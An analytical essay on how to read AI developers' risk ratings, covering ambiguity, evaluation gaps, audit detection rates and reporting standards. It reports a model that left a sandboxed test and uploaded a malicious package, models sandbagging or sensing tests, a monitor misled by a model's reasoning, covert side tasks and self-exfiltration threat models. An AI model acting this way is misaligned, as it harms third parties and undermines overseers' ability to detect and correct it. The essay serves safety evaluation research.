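# AI risk estimates whose derivation cannot be checked: how to read them, what disclosure adds, and how to decide

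## Safety claims, risk and ambiguity

Companies that build frontier models, which are among the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time, commonly test a new model for dangerous abilities and behaviour before release and publish a document on the results. Many of these documents contain a safety claim, which is a statement that the model's risk is below some level or acceptable for a given use. On 1 September 2026 the American developer Anthropic released one model in two configurations, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1. The accompanying *System Card* (2026) rated the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment, in which a model acts towards ends its developers did not intend, as "low rather than very low". Anthropic is concerned that a model that people rely on heavily, that has wide access to sensitive systems and that can act on its own and hide what it does might take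 steps that irreversibly raise the odds of a later global catastrophe.

Anthropic used the same rating three weeks later in its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, and in November Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reported the same rating for the next model.

Several kinds of reader have to act on the word "low". Regulators in California and the EU are among them, since Anthropic maintains a compliance framework for California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act and the EU's code of practice on general-purpose AI. *Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025) adds insurers who price catastrophic losses, governments that may have to cover some of the damage, and the AI firms themselves. Public shareholders were added on 19 November 2026, when Anthropic's share offering raised more than $81 billion,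 according to *Anthropic Accused of Recklessness as it Goes Public* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026). A regulator can often ask for more documents and wait, but an insurer has to turn "low" into a premium, and a board member of a bank that wants to run the model on its own systems has to vote yes or no.

An evaluation is a test of what a model can do or tends to do, used as evidence about risk. A model report, which Anthropic calls a system card, is the document a developer publishes on a model's testing and risks. A capability threshold is a level of ability, set in advance, at which a developer considers a model dangerous enough to need stronger safeguards. Anthropic's CB-2 threshold, for example, is the point at which a model could replace the scarce specialists a team would need to develop a novel chemical or biological weapon. A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that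 a system is safe enough for a stated use. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), the August document that both system cards rely on for their misalignment rating, is close to a safety case. Its section on misalignment argues from eight numbered claims, the first of which is "Models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities".

### Known and unknown probabilities

Safety standards define risk by the probability and severity of harm. For frontier AI, *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) prefers ISO/IEC Guide 51, which covers harm to people. A risk estimate is a judgement of both probability and severity, in numbers or in words.

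Insurers have a formula for the same idea. Carpenter and colleagues start from a standard one, the compound Poisson process, in which the total loss up to time t is

X(t) = Z₁ + Z₂ + … + Z_N(t)

N(t) counts the harmful events up to time t, and each Z is the loss from one event. The average loss per year is the expected number of events per year times the average loss per event. If an event happens once every thousand years on average and costs $10 billion, the average loss is $10 million a year, and an insurer would start from that figure when setting a premium.

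The formula works only if someone can supply the rate. Economists since Frank Knight (1921) have separated cases where the probabilities are known from cases where they are not. Chen (2024), in *Is ambiguity aversion a preference?*, calls the first "risk" and the second "ambiguity". Safety engineers use "risk" more broadly. When a developer calls a model's risk low, the word has the engineer's sense, and the claim may or may not involve ambiguity. Suppose the insurer's event might come once in a thousand years or once in fifty, and the evidence does not settle which. The average yearly loss then lies anywhere from $10 million to $200 million. The set of probabilities that the evidence leaves open is the probability range.

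In 1961 Daniel Ellsberg proposed a thought experiment in which people's dislike of ambiguity leads them to choices that no single probability can explain. Urn A holds 50 red balls and 50 black balls. Urn B also holds 100 red and black balls, but in an unknown proportion. You draw one ball from an urn of your choice and win $100 if it has the colour you bet on. Many people choose urn A whether the bet is on red or on black.

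Suppose that such a person assigns a single probability, p, to drawing red from urn B. The probability of drawing black from urn B is then 1 − p. Every bet pays $100 or nothing, so a person who wants the money and maximizes expected utility picks the bet with the better chance of winning.

| Bet | Choice | What the choice implies |
|---|---|---|
| $100 if red | Urn A over urn B | p < 0.5 |
| $100 if black | Urn A over urn B | 1 − p < 0.5, so p > 0.5 |

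No value of p satisfies both lines. An ordinary dislike of gambling does not explain the pattern, because both urns offer the same two prizes, so how much a person values $100 does not affect the comparison. The contradiction comes from the strict preference for urn A on both colours, since indifference between the urns would be consistent with p at exactly 0.5.

That preference is called ambiguity aversion. According to Chen, most subjects in the usual experiment show it, although later experiments have given conflicting results about its cause. Theorists disagree about whether it is an error. Leonard Savage's axioms of rational choice require a single probability, while other rules, such as judging each bet by its worst case, allow a person to choose urn A both times without contradiction.

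The distinction between risk and ambiguity helps in interpreting Anthropic's rating. The company raised misalignment risk from "very low" to "low" in August 2026 because incidents in cybersecurity evaluations had made it less certain, but wrote that its arguments probably still supported the lower rating. So its best guess about the risk seems to have changed little, while the range of estimates it took seriously grew wider. An insurer who sees only the one-word rating cannot tell whether harm has become more likely or just harder to judge. These call for different responses, since more testing might narrow the range without changing the best guess.

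Everybody knows that urn B holds only red and black balls, but Carpenter and colleagues argue that analysts of frontier AI cannot even list the harmful events, let alone attach probabilities to them. They call this "deep ambiguity". Anthropic's August report examines eight pathways by which misalignment could lead to catastrophe, and one of its eight claims is that this list is good enough. In *Making sense of the misalignment risk model*, a post on LessWrong, an outside reader found the support for that claim unsatisfying, because it amounted to Anthropic having tried its best to think of other pathways. The complaint is fair, but it is not clear what a better argument would look like, since nobody can produce evidence about a pathway that nobody has imagined.

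### Ranges, conflicting estimates and single figures

Ambiguity reaches a decision-maker in different forms, and the form affects what the decision-maker can do about it.

The simplest form is a range. An assessor who puts the yearly probability of a serious incident between 1% and 5% shows how much uncertainty they think the evidence leaves. The reader can then test a decision at both ends. If a board would approve the model at both 1% and 5%, the ambiguity doesn't affect its vote. Ranges can also describe quantities other than probabilities. The blogger thezvi, in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, cites an estimate by METR, which tests frontier models, that AI was speeding up Anthropic's AI research by a factor of about 1.9, and possibly as much as 3.

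A word like "low" also covers a range, but the reader has to guess its limits. Comparing models does not fix this. In its risk report on an earlier model, Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic called the overall risk "very low, but higher than for previous models", which ranks the models by risk but gives no scale for measuring it.

Estimates can also conflict. If one assessor says 1% and another says 5%, the endpoints are the same as before, but neither assessor has said that the truth may lie in between. They have seen different evidence or read the same evidence differently, and the reader needs to find out which. Anthropic's testing of Mythos 5.1 produced a similar conflict, about how much help the model gives rather than about a probability. Chemistry experts scored its usefulness for weapons development on a scale from 0 to 4. Two gave it a 3, meaning it was comparable to a knowledgeable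 specialist. A third gave it a 0, meaning it provided no useful information beyond textbooks and a simple web search. The mean is 2, which none of them gave, and it doesn't show why they disagreed. A regulator would want to know whether the third expert set a harder task, used the model badly, or noticed errors that the other two missed.

A safety claim can involve both a range of estimates and a conflict between sources. Anthropic treats a sustained, AI-driven doubling of its pace of progress as a sign that a model has crossed its threshold for automated research. METR's central figure of 1.9 is just short of a doubling, and its upper figure is well above it. Anthropic concluded that Mythos 5.2 did not cross the threshold, but thezvi thought the estimate left no room for confidence about that. METR's estimate was for a different internal model, which thezvi described as reasonably close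 to Mythos 5.2 in ability, so the two positions do not contradict each other outright.

A single precise figure can still involve ambiguity. Suppose a developer puts the yearly probability of some catastrophe at 1%, using a process that the reader cannot check. The reader still has to judge whether that process is any good.

Some invented values illustrate the effect. Let t be the reader's probability that the process is sound. If it is sound, the probability of the catastrophe is 1%. If it is not, the figure carries no information, and the reader's other evidence allows anything from 0% to 20%. The reader's overall probability then lies between 0.01t and 0.01t + 0.2(1 − t), which is 0.9% to 2.9% when t is 0.9 and 0.5% to 10.5% when t is 0.5. A reader who cannot decide between these two values of t has to allow for the whole range from 0.5% to 10.5%. For an author who knows that the process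 is sound, t is 1 and the range narrows to 1%.

A figure can therefore be ambiguous to its reader but not to its author. Chen points out that this is often true of Ellsberg's urn in the laboratory. The experimenter has usually filled urn B and knows the mix, or the subjects suspect so. Avoiding urn B may then be a reasonable habit from ordinary life, where it is often unwise to trade with someone who knows more about the goods.

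The habit is easier to justify when the better-informed party is selling something. Developers earn money from models that they have declared safe enough to release, and they choose what to put in their reports. *Anthropic Risk Report*, by thezvi, counts the August document as moderately good news, on the presumption that Anthropic was not "silently omitting the worst of it". A reader outside the company has little choice but to make some assumption about whether it was.

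### Why the reader cannot check

The comparison with the experimenter is limited because an experimenter can empty the urn and count the balls, while a developer may know much more than its readers and still not know the probability. It therefore matters whether a process is opaque because the developer is withholding information or because it doesn't know the probability either.

Sometimes the author does not disclose how an estimate was derived. Anthropic reports that its internal measures show no sustained doubling in the pace of its research, but it redacted many of those measures from the public version of the August report. In the Mythos Preview report, Anthropic said it redacted text that could increase the risk of misuse or was commercially sensitive. A company can still let a chosen outsider see what it withholds from the public. For its *2025 pilot risk report* (2025), Anthropic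 showed METR all the redacted text and asked whether the redactions were appropriate. But outside checks can also rely on undisclosed evidence. When METR assessed the research abilities of Mythos 5.1, it relied partly on a source it could not disclose, and that source made it more confident about the upper limit of what the model could do.

In other cases the author describes the process but the reader still cannot verify it. For example, CoBench, one of Anthropic's internal evaluations, places a model in the company's infrastructure as it stood at a past moment, with the code, logs and internal messages from that time. The model has to find the cause of a problem that Anthropic's engineers later solved. A model then grades the answer against the cause the engineers identified. Anthropic thinks a model able to replace its research staff would score at least 85%, and Mythos 5.1 scored below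 that. An outsider can follow these steps but cannot repeat the test, because it is built from Anthropic's private records.

Anthropic gives the most weight on this question to looser evidence. Its staff used Mythos 5.1 in their daily work and thought it was not close to being able to replace them. The company described the model's weaknesses in general terms and quoted no specific examples. The staff's opinion may well be correct, but a reader has almost no way to check it.

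The hardest case is a process that its own authors do not understand well. Anthropic uses classifiers, programs that screen conversations and block those that might help someone build a biological weapon. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes a gap in this screening that lasted from May 2025 to April 2026. A blog post on the same disclosure, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), adds that the company had not noticed the gap earlier and afterwards gave known chemical and biological weapons a worse rating. During those eleven months Anthropic's staff, much like its readers, relied on a safeguard that was not running everywhere they thought it was.

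Authors may also doubt what their tests measure. One of Anthropic's evaluations asks a model to design DNA fragments that get past the screening used by gene synthesis companies. Anthropic has become concerned that the scores are weak evidence of whether the designs would work biologically, and it plans to drop the test. A broader difficulty is that models can suspect they are being tested. Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 voiced this suspicion more often than any other recent Claude model, and according to Help Net Security, Anthropic accepts that this makes their behaviour in real use harder to predict. If the company published every transcript, readers could see how often the suspicion arose, but they still would not know what the models do when they believe nobody is testing them.

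## Tracing a safety claim back to its evidence

A reader who cannot repeat a developer's tests can still follow the reasoning from the tests to the safety claim. That reasoning usually has six steps. The developer works out how the model could cause harm (the threat model) and chooses tests that stand in for that harm. It then tries to bring out the model's full ability in those tests, scores the results, compares the scores with a threshold, and combines everything into an overall judgement.

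*Declare and Justify* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) sets out the assumptions behind the early steps. In *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims*, Stein-Perlman (2025) reviewed reports from OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic and concluded that the companies usually did not explain why their results, which often looked strong, meant that a model was safe.

### From threat model to overall judgement

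To assess the threat model, a reader needs to know which routes to harm the developer considered and which it left out. Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), published in April for Claude Mythos Preview, is fairly clear about both. It covers six pathways, including sabotage of safety research and the model copying itself out of the company. It excludes honest mistakes and deliberate misuse by people. It also excludes harm through outside customers, because few of them had access. By August, Anthropic had added two pathways, one through other AI developers and one through governments.

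Readers can easily find the routes to harm that a report says it excluded, but to look for routes that nobody thought of, they have to compare the report's list with something else, such as recent incidents. thezvi did this with Anthropic's August report and objected that it concentrated on intentional harm, whereas most of the harm in OpenAI's failures before its agents attacked the AI platform Hugging Face was incidental. Barnett and Thiergart think a complete list is easier to defend for misuse, because evaluators have to find only the routes that human attackers would find. A model acting on its own may notice routes that people do not.

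Developers test models on proxy tasks that resemble part of a dangerous task, such as building a weapon, rather than on the dangerous task itself. Failure at a proxy task is evidence of safety only if a model would have to succeed at the proxy to succeed at the real task. If the model could cause the harm in some other way, its failure rules out very little. When a developer reports topics and scores without explaining why the proxy is necessary, readers have to guess what a failure would rule out. Google DeepMind, for example, concluded that Gemini 2.5 Pro lacked dangerous chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear capabilities. It mentioned open-ended testing, but the only results it shared came from six multiple-choice tests, with no human scores for comparison.

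A test can also become saturated, meaning that models score too near the top for it to tell them apart. Anthropic wrote in its report on Claude Sonnet 3.7 that LAB-Bench, a biology test, was saturated and that it no longer considered the test valid for ruling out danger. Stein-Perlman noticed that Anthropic did not repeat this warning for Claude 4 and reported only that its models were below the threshold. A reader would find the omission only by comparing the two reports.

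Elicitation is the use of prompts, tools or further training to bring out a model's full ability in a test. The reader needs to know what the evaluators tried, because weak elicitation makes a capable model look safe. On part of RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks, Anthropic got a score of 0.21 from Claude Sonnet 3.6 and 0.24 from its successor, Sonnet 3.7, but METR had earlier got 0.51 from Sonnet 3.6. Anthropic wrote that its scores were not directly comparable with METR's but did not explain the difference. Other researchers redid some of Meta's cybersecurity tests with better elicitation and raised the score on one set from 5% to 100%. Stein-Perlman adds that Meta's model did not have dangerous cyber capabilities, so Meta's conclusion was true even though its tests had not supported it. Stein-Perlman calls these examples cherry-picked, since the public information does not allow a systematic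 comparison.

The amount of elicitation needed depends on the threat model. For misuse, evaluators can give themselves advantages that users lack, such as training the model further and using a version without safety training. If they still cannot get dangerous help from it, users with ordinary access probably can't either. Barnett and Thiergart argue that for a model acting on its own, evaluators must get close to the true limit of its ability, and the model may underperform on purpose. They do not see how anyone could currently justify claiming to have reached that limit.

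Scoring rules can change a result as much as elicitation does. A model that solves a task on 10% of its attempts scores 0.1 if it gets one attempt. A user who can make ten independent attempts and recognise a correct answer succeeds about 65% of the time, since 1 − 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.65. Google DeepMind first reported a score of about 0.15 on its only AI research test, based on single attempts, and later recalculated it as about 0.72 using several attempts. Stein-Perlman prefers the higher kind of score because real users can often try again. That seems right for someone who wants help with code, but a model trying to sabotage a system unnoticed might be caught at its first failure. *Position: AI Evaluations Should be Grounded on a Theory of Capability* (2026) argues more broadly that a score is an inference about ability, not a direct measurement, and gives experimental evidence that the score can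 depend strongly on the evaluator's modelling assumptions.

Missing thresholds were the most common fault among Stein-Perlman's examples. OpenAI wrote in 2025 that its models were "on the cusp" of meaningfully helping novices create known biological threats. Its o3 model did well on one of four biology tests and matched or beat the expert baseline on the other three, but OpenAI did not state what result would have crossed the threshold. Its Deep Research model solved 70% of a set of professional-level hacking challenges, and OpenAI again gave no figure for comparison. Anthropic reported only that Claude Opus 4 did "generally" better on three simulated networks than Sonnet 3.7, which had already passed two of them. Google DeepMind gave no cyber thresholds either, although Stein-Perlman accepted that its scores were low enough to suggest safety.

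A threshold can also change between reports. Anthropic narrowed its CB-2 threshold to the replacement of scarce specialists, and thezvi worries that this leaves out other routes to harm. Anyone comparing ratings over time should check that the threshold hasn't changed.

To assess the overall judgement, a reader needs the reasons for the rating and any serious disagreement about it. In 2025 Anthropic repeatedly observed that Claude Sonnet 4 was less capable than Opus 4, which it thought might be dangerous. But a model less capable than Opus 4 could still be dangerous. Anthropic disclosed more in its August 2026 report by including Claude's review of it. According to The Next Web, Claude described one part of the report as "more reassuring than the full record supports" and revealed that senior staff had argued both for and against raising the risk level. Anthropic accepted the criticisms as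 fair. The review was not independent, because Claude is Anthropic's own product, but it told readers about a dispute they could not have seen from the rating alone.

### Requiring developers to state their assumptions

Barnett and Thiergart want regulators to make developers do more of this tracing themselves. A developer that relies on evaluations would have to publish a list of its assumptions and justify each one. Outside experts would review the justifications. For an existing model, the main assumptions are that the threat model is complete, the proxy tasks are valid and the elicitation is adequate. Developers could withhold details that might, for example, alert attackers to a new method. They could still run tests whose assumptions they cannot justify, but they could not use the results to argue that a system is safe.

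Claims about future models need more support. Developers look for precursor capabilities, which they expect to appear before the dangerous ones, and plan to stop or add safeguards when they see them. This works only if the precursors come first and the gap in computing power between the two is large enough for a scheduled test to fall within it. Barnett and Thiergart think nobody can currently justify assuming a large enough gap, since the precursor and the dangerous capability could arise together from a common cause. A board member who approves a model because it is "not close" to a threshold, and plans to look again at the next release, is relying on that gap.

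Under the proposal, regulators could stop development, and some deployments, if tests revealed a high enough probability of danger or if the developer's justifications were inadequate. For high-risk systems, the assumptions would have to hold "with very high probability". Barnett and Thiergart argue that several assumptions about autonomous models cannot be justified today, so a strict regulator who agreed with them would have to halt frontier development now. Someone who thinks imperfect evidence is good enough for some decisions will reject that conclusion but can still use the list of assumptions. For example, an insurer could price a policy differently after learning that a reassuring test result depended on an untested assumption about elicitation.

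### What Anthropic's 2026 reports added

Anthropic's 2026 reports correct some of the faults Stein-Perlman found. The February risk report organizes its argument about sabotage into numbered claims and lists the evidence under each. The April update on Mythos Preview goes through its six pathways and labels each reason for reassurance weak or moderate.

One argument in the update shows how far a reader can now trace a safety claim back to its evidence. Anthropic claims that Mythos Preview could not reliably carry out complex tasks in secret. Part of the evidence comes from SHADE-Arena, a test in which the model has to complete a hidden side task without detection. When reasoning at length, Mythos Preview succeeded about 3.8% of the time, up from about 0% for earlier models. Staff searched for prompts that would raise the rate and tried a version of the model trained to comply with harmful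 requests, but neither made much difference. They did not train the model on the task itself, so they could not rule out that it had underperformed deliberately.

The update also reports weaknesses in the proxy. None of the tests matches the tasks in the pathways. SHADE-Arena puts the secret instruction in the prompt, which may make it harder to hide than a goal the model already had. A training error further weakens the evidence, because the code that rewarded the model had access to its private reasoning in about 8% of training episodes. Anthropic did not know how much this had affected the model's tendency to reason openly.

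Anthropic calls the success rates "low in absolute terms" but still does not say what rate would be too high. In the update's section on observations that could change the assessment, Anthropic says only that many findings could, and that it would probably repeat the analysis for new training runs. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) rated the risk from misaligned models "very low, but not fully negligible". In August 2026 the rating was "low", but a reader of the reports cannot tell what evidence would have made it "moderate".

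For automated research, the problem has shifted from unexplained scores to uninformative tests. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* found that Anthropic's judgement about Claude Opus 4.6 relied mainly on a survey of 16 staff, because the model had saturated most of the relevant tests. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reported that by August Anthropic was less confident, because its most concrete tests no longer captured improvements in its models. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* notes that the company nevertheless kept the rating at "low". Sixteen people who use a model every day may judge it better than a saturated test can, but colleagues who use it for similar work could miss the same things.

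Anthropic can reasonably reply that much of this criticism is possible only because it disclosed the training error, the limits of its elicitation and the gaps between its tests and its threat model. Omitting them would have made the document more reassuring without making the model any safer.

### What a clean result is worth

A reader who can follow all six steps still needs to know the assessment's detection rate, which is the probability that the assessment finds a dangerous property when the model has it. This rate determines how much a clean result should reassure the reader.

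Suppose a reader starts with a 10% probability that a model has some dangerous property. The assessment raises a false alarm for 5% of models without the property, and this time it finds nothing. If d is the detection rate, Bayes' rule gives

P(property, given nothing found) = 0.1(1 − d) / [0.1(1 − d) + 0.9 × 0.95]

Of 1,000 such models, 100 would have the property and 900 would not. Given the false-alarm rate, 855 of the 900 would pass.

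| Detection rate | Models with the property that pass | Models without it that pass | Probability that a model which passed has the property |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 10 | 855 | 1.2% |
| 0.5 | 50 | 855 | 5.5% |
| 0.2 | 80 | 855 | 8.6% |

A reader who thinks the detection rate could be anywhere from 0.2 to 0.9 is left with a probability of 1.2% to 8.6% after a single clean result. The upper end is only slightly below the 10% the reader started with. The false-alarm rate matters much less. If it were 20%, the figure in the top row would rise only to 1.4%.

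More tests help if they miss different models. If two independent assessments each had a detection rate of 0.5 and both came back clean, the probability would fall to about 3.0%. It would stay at 5.5% if both assessments missed exactly the same models.

Anthropic does not give a detection rate for its assessment of Mythos Preview. The April update gives three possible reasons why the assessment found no coherent misaligned goals: the model had none, it hid them, or the tests never brought them out. Anthropic considers hiding unlikely because the model is bad at keeping secrets. To cover behaviour that tests might not bring out, it relies on records of staff using the model for real work, which also helps with the problem that models may recognise tests. It concludes with "moderate confidence" that the model has no unknown tendencies that would raise the risk. That confidence depends on both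 how likely such tendencies were before testing and how well the assessment would find them. A reader who disagrees with Anthropic about one of these can't adjust the conclusion without knowing what Anthropic assumed about the other.

The update offers some evidence about detection. Anthropic's researchers gave models known problems, through training or instructions, and checked whether the company's auditing methods found them.

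| Models with a known problem | Result |
|---|---|
| One Claude Haiku 3.5 model with a subtle misalignment, trained to be hard to discover | Human investigators found it |
| Ten cases of Claude Sonnet 3.5 with instructions to behave oddly | An automated audit found seven |
| Four Claude Sonnet 4 models trained to be subtly misaligned | An automated audit rated all four as less aligned than comparison models |
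| Three Claude Sonnet 4.5 models trained to undermine Anthropic, but not to hide it | A person working with an automated agent found all three and wrongly flagged neither of two harmless models |
| One model that put flaws in code only after repeated use of the same memory file | The audit missed it |

The audits caught 15 of the 19 (79%), but that is not a reliable estimate of the detection rate for Mythos Preview, because the exercises used different methods, mostly on weaker models, and the researchers chose which problems to plant. The results suggest that the rate depends on the kind of problem. Anthropic accepts this and expects audits to find misalignment that affects a model's behaviour broadly. It is less confident that they would find misalignment that appears only in rare circumstances.

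This difference affects which risks remain after a clean result. Suppose, again with invented figures, that the reader's 10% is split evenly between broad problems, with a detection rate of 0.9, and rare ones, with a rate of 0.2. A clean result lowers the total to 5%, and rare problems make up about eight-ninths of that. An insurer would then learn more by asking about unusual conditions of use than by requesting another general audit.

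Later in 2026 Anthropic learned that its audits had missed the severity of misalignment in models it had already tested. Before release, Anthropic had described Claude Mythos 5's behaviour in tests as roughly comparable to that of Claude Opus 4.8. In one of four incidents that Anthropic later assessed, Mythos 5 was taking a hacking test that was supposed to have no internet access, but a setup mistake had left the connection open. The model uploaded a malicious software package to a public repository, and 15 systems installed it. Anthropic acknowledged that its pre-release auditing "did not warn us that misalignment of this severity was present".

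The behaviour was common in a simulated exercise based on the incidents. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in roughly 80% of runs, compared with roughly 30% for Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1. Anthropic's earlier tests had never combined a task that had no permitted solution with mixed signs about whether the situation was real or simulated, so their detection rate for this behaviour was probably close to zero. Anthropic has added such an exercise to its pre-release tests and thinks other gaps are likely.

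A search of past records also has a detection rate. Anthropic found three of the four incidents by scanning about 141,000 transcripts, but that scan left out a set of transcripts containing the fourth. A wider scan of about 481 million transcripts found all four again and no others as severe. This is encouraging, but a scan with a detection rate of 0.8 would find all four known incidents about 41% of the time, so four cases are too few to show that the rate is above 0.8.

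Anthropic responds that an audit is only one layer of protection. It assesses separately whether a model would attempt harm and whether monitoring and security would stop it. Monitoring caught the planted model that the audit had missed, and Anthropic found that the cyber classifiers on one of its released models would have blocked the three incidents it studied in depth. A missed property is therefore less likely to lead to harm than the detection rate alone implies, provided the layers do not fail together. But one set of Anthropic's new monitors would have missed the Mythos 5 incident, because the model's written reasoning led the monitor to classify the environment as a simulation.

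## Reporting how an evaluation was done

To judge an assessment's detection rate, a reader needs to know how the developer ran each test. Model reports vary widely in how much of this information they include. One report gives the number of questions but no human scores for comparison, while another gives human scores but no margin of error. Sometimes a developer changes a published test without explaining the change. Clinical researchers had a similar problem and adopted CONSORT, a checklist of what a trial report should contain. Since 2025, researchers and government institutes have proposed comparable formats for AI evaluations.

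### What STREAM requires

*STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) proposes A Standard for Transparently Reporting Evaluations in AI Model Reports (STREAM), developed with comments from 23 experts in government, civil society, universities and AI companies. Version 1 covers benchmarks (fixed sets of questions or tasks) that test chemical and biological abilities. It does not fully cover red-teaming, in which people try to get harmful output from a model, or uplift studies, which measure how much a model improves people's performance.

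The standard has 28 criteria in six groups. A developer earns one point for satisfying a criterion, half a point for meeting a stated minimum, and nothing otherwise. The information has to be in the model report itself, so a human score that appears only in the paper that introduced the benchmark doesn't count.

| Group | Criteria | What the developer should report |
|---|---|---|
| Threat relevance | 3 | The threat model, the scores that would rule a danger in or out, a sample question and answer |
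| Test construction and scoring | 9 | Number and type of questions, origin of the grading criteria, who or what graded the answers |
| Elicitation | 3 | Exact model version, safeguards active during the test, prompts and other techniques |
| Model performance | 3 | Average or best scores, uncertainty and number of runs, results under other conditions |
| Baseline | 5 | Human scores and how the evaluators got them, or another comparison and the reason for it |
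| Interpretation | 5 | The overall conclusion and its evidence, what would disprove it, forecasts, time allowed for review, disagreements |

Suppose a model report contained only one sentence about a test: "The model scored 58% on our laboratory troubleshooting benchmark." This entry would fail all three criteria on threat relevance, because a reader could not tell which danger the test relates to, how hard the questions are, or whether 58% is reassuring.

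McCaslin and colleagues wrote a sample entry that meets the criterion for ruling a danger in or out. The developer in the entry states in advance that a score below 60% would be strong evidence that the model lacks expert-level troubleshooting ability, because novices with an undergraduate science education score 60% and the developer thinks the multiple-choice test is much easier than helping with real laboratory work. A score above 60% would be minor evidence of the ability and would call for more testing. The developer also says that about 30% of the questions cover a narrow set of techniques that most attackers would probably not need. An outside biologist could dispute any of these points and judge how much the objection weakens the conclusion.

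STREAM's scoring criteria call for a report to state how closely human graders agreed and, if a model did the grading, whether anyone compared its grades with those of people or other models. These criteria matter most when graders disagree, as the chemistry experts who scored Mythos 5.1 did.

The elicitation criteria address another way a developer might make a model look safe, which is to test only the version that refuses dangerous requests. A low score on that version is weak evidence of what the model could do once somebody got around the refusals. A reader who knows which safeguards were active can allow for this.

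When explaining how it interpreted the results, the developer should state how long staff had to study them before release, because results that arrived the day before could hardly have delayed the release. The developer should also say what evidence would disprove its conclusion, which Anthropic did not do for its ratings of "very low" and "low".

STREAM grades how well a test is reported, not how good the test is. A developer could run a weak test of ten easy chemistry questions, describe it fully, admit that the result plays no part in the safety assessment, and still earn full marks for the entry. This is intended, because the reader can then see that the test is worth little. McCaslin and colleagues warn against using the standard to judge whether a model is safe. The standard also assumes that the developer is telling the truth. They cite Volkswagen's manipulation of its emissions tests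 as a lesson from another industry, but a complete and dishonest report on those tests could have satisfied a checklist.

### How three model reports compared with the standard

*What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) applies STREAM, a standard that all three researchers had helped to write, to the reports on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro. For most of the tests, two of the researchers graded each entry separately, and the whole group then settled disagreements by discussion or, in a few cases, by majority vote. They sent their grades to the companies and considered any objections before finishing.

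Some of STREAM's criteria are alternatives, since a test has either human or automated grading and either has a human baseline or lacks one. Counting each set of alternatives once leaves 23 criteria. Taken together, the reports at least partly met 16 of these, including eight that at least one report fully met. No report met the other seven. Individual entries did much worse than the reports combined.

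| Model report | Test | Criteria at least partly met |
|---|---|---|
| o3 | ProtocolQA, on laboratory protocols | 11 of 20 that applied |
| o3 | Long-form biorisk questions | 8 of 22 that applied |
| Claude Opus 4 | Its best-reported test | 11 of 23 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Its best-reported tests | 5 of 19 |

Each developer did something well that another left out. Google DeepMind gave labelled confidence intervals for the Virology Capabilities Test, which asks models to find problems in laboratory protocols. The other two developers gave no such intervals, but they reported human scores for the same test, which Google DeepMind omitted. OpenAI clearly explained how it had changed ProtocolQA from multiple-choice to open-ended questions. Among other things, all three reports left out a sample question, a full account of elicitation and a concrete statement of what would disprove the developer's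 conclusion.

Reed and colleagues also found that some omissions changed what a reader would conclude. The Gemini report compared Gemini 2.5 Pro only with earlier Gemini models. The researchers added published scores from human experts and found that the model beat the experts on three of the six tests and was plausibly within the margin of error on the other three. The virology comparison favoured the model because the experts had taken a harder version of the test. Even so, the human scores make it harder to accept, without further argument, Google DeepMind's conclusion that the model lacked dangerous capabilities.

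In the o3 report, OpenAI gave both o3 and its predecessor o1 a score of 59% on the virology test, using a version in which the model picks one correct answer. SecureBio, which developed the test, later recommended a harder version in which the model has to identify every correct answer. On that version, o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%. SecureBio had not yet published its advice when OpenAI released the report, but OpenAI could still have warned readers that the easier version might not show whether o3 had improved on o1.

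Anthropic reported giving Claude Opus 4 a private test of 33 questions on biological weapons but did not show any of them. Readers could not tell whether the questions tested the model's ability to recall facts or to plan a procedure, and these abilities would be evidence of quite different dangers.

The researchers chose the three reports in the sample partly because they were unusually detailed, and all three predate STREAM. The results therefore probably make the industry look better than it was in spring 2025, and they don't show how much developers have improved since.

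One of the gaps remained in November 2026. In its report on Claude Mythos 5.2, Anthropic described an exercise in which specialist teams used the model on hard scientific tasks, but did not state what result would have put the model over the CB-2 threshold. Graders estimated that reproducing the teams' work without the model would have taken 15 working days, up from 8.4 for an earlier model, and no submission scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. thezvi agreed that the model had not crossed the threshold but asked what higher number would have crossed it. STREAM does not strictly apply because the exercise was not a benchmark, but its criterion on ruling a danger in or out covers this missing information.

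### What a confidence interval covers

A reader who knows the score and the number of questions can work out part of the uncertainty without the developer's help. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of government institutions that test AI, has published a series of posts on good practice. *What information should AI evaluators share?*, the post on reporting by Canada's innovation department (ISED), recommends a confidence interval for almost every evaluation and gives the example of a model that answers 83 of 100 questions correctly.

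The interval describes how well the model would do on other questions of the same kind. One standard formula, the Wilson interval, uses the observed success rate p, the number of questions n and, for 95% confidence, z = 1.96:

[p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)] / (1 + z²/n)

With p = 0.83 and n = 100, the interval is about 74% to 89%, which matches ISED's figures. If evaluators drew many such sets of questions and calculated an interval from each, about 95% of the intervals would contain the model's true success rate.

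A rival model that scores 87 has an interval of about 79% to 92%. The two intervals overlap heavily, and ISED concludes that there may be no statistical reason to think either model better. Calculated directly, the 4-point difference has a 95% interval of about −6 to +14, which includes zero. Each model would have to answer roughly 610 questions before a 4-point difference at these scores could be distinguished from chance.

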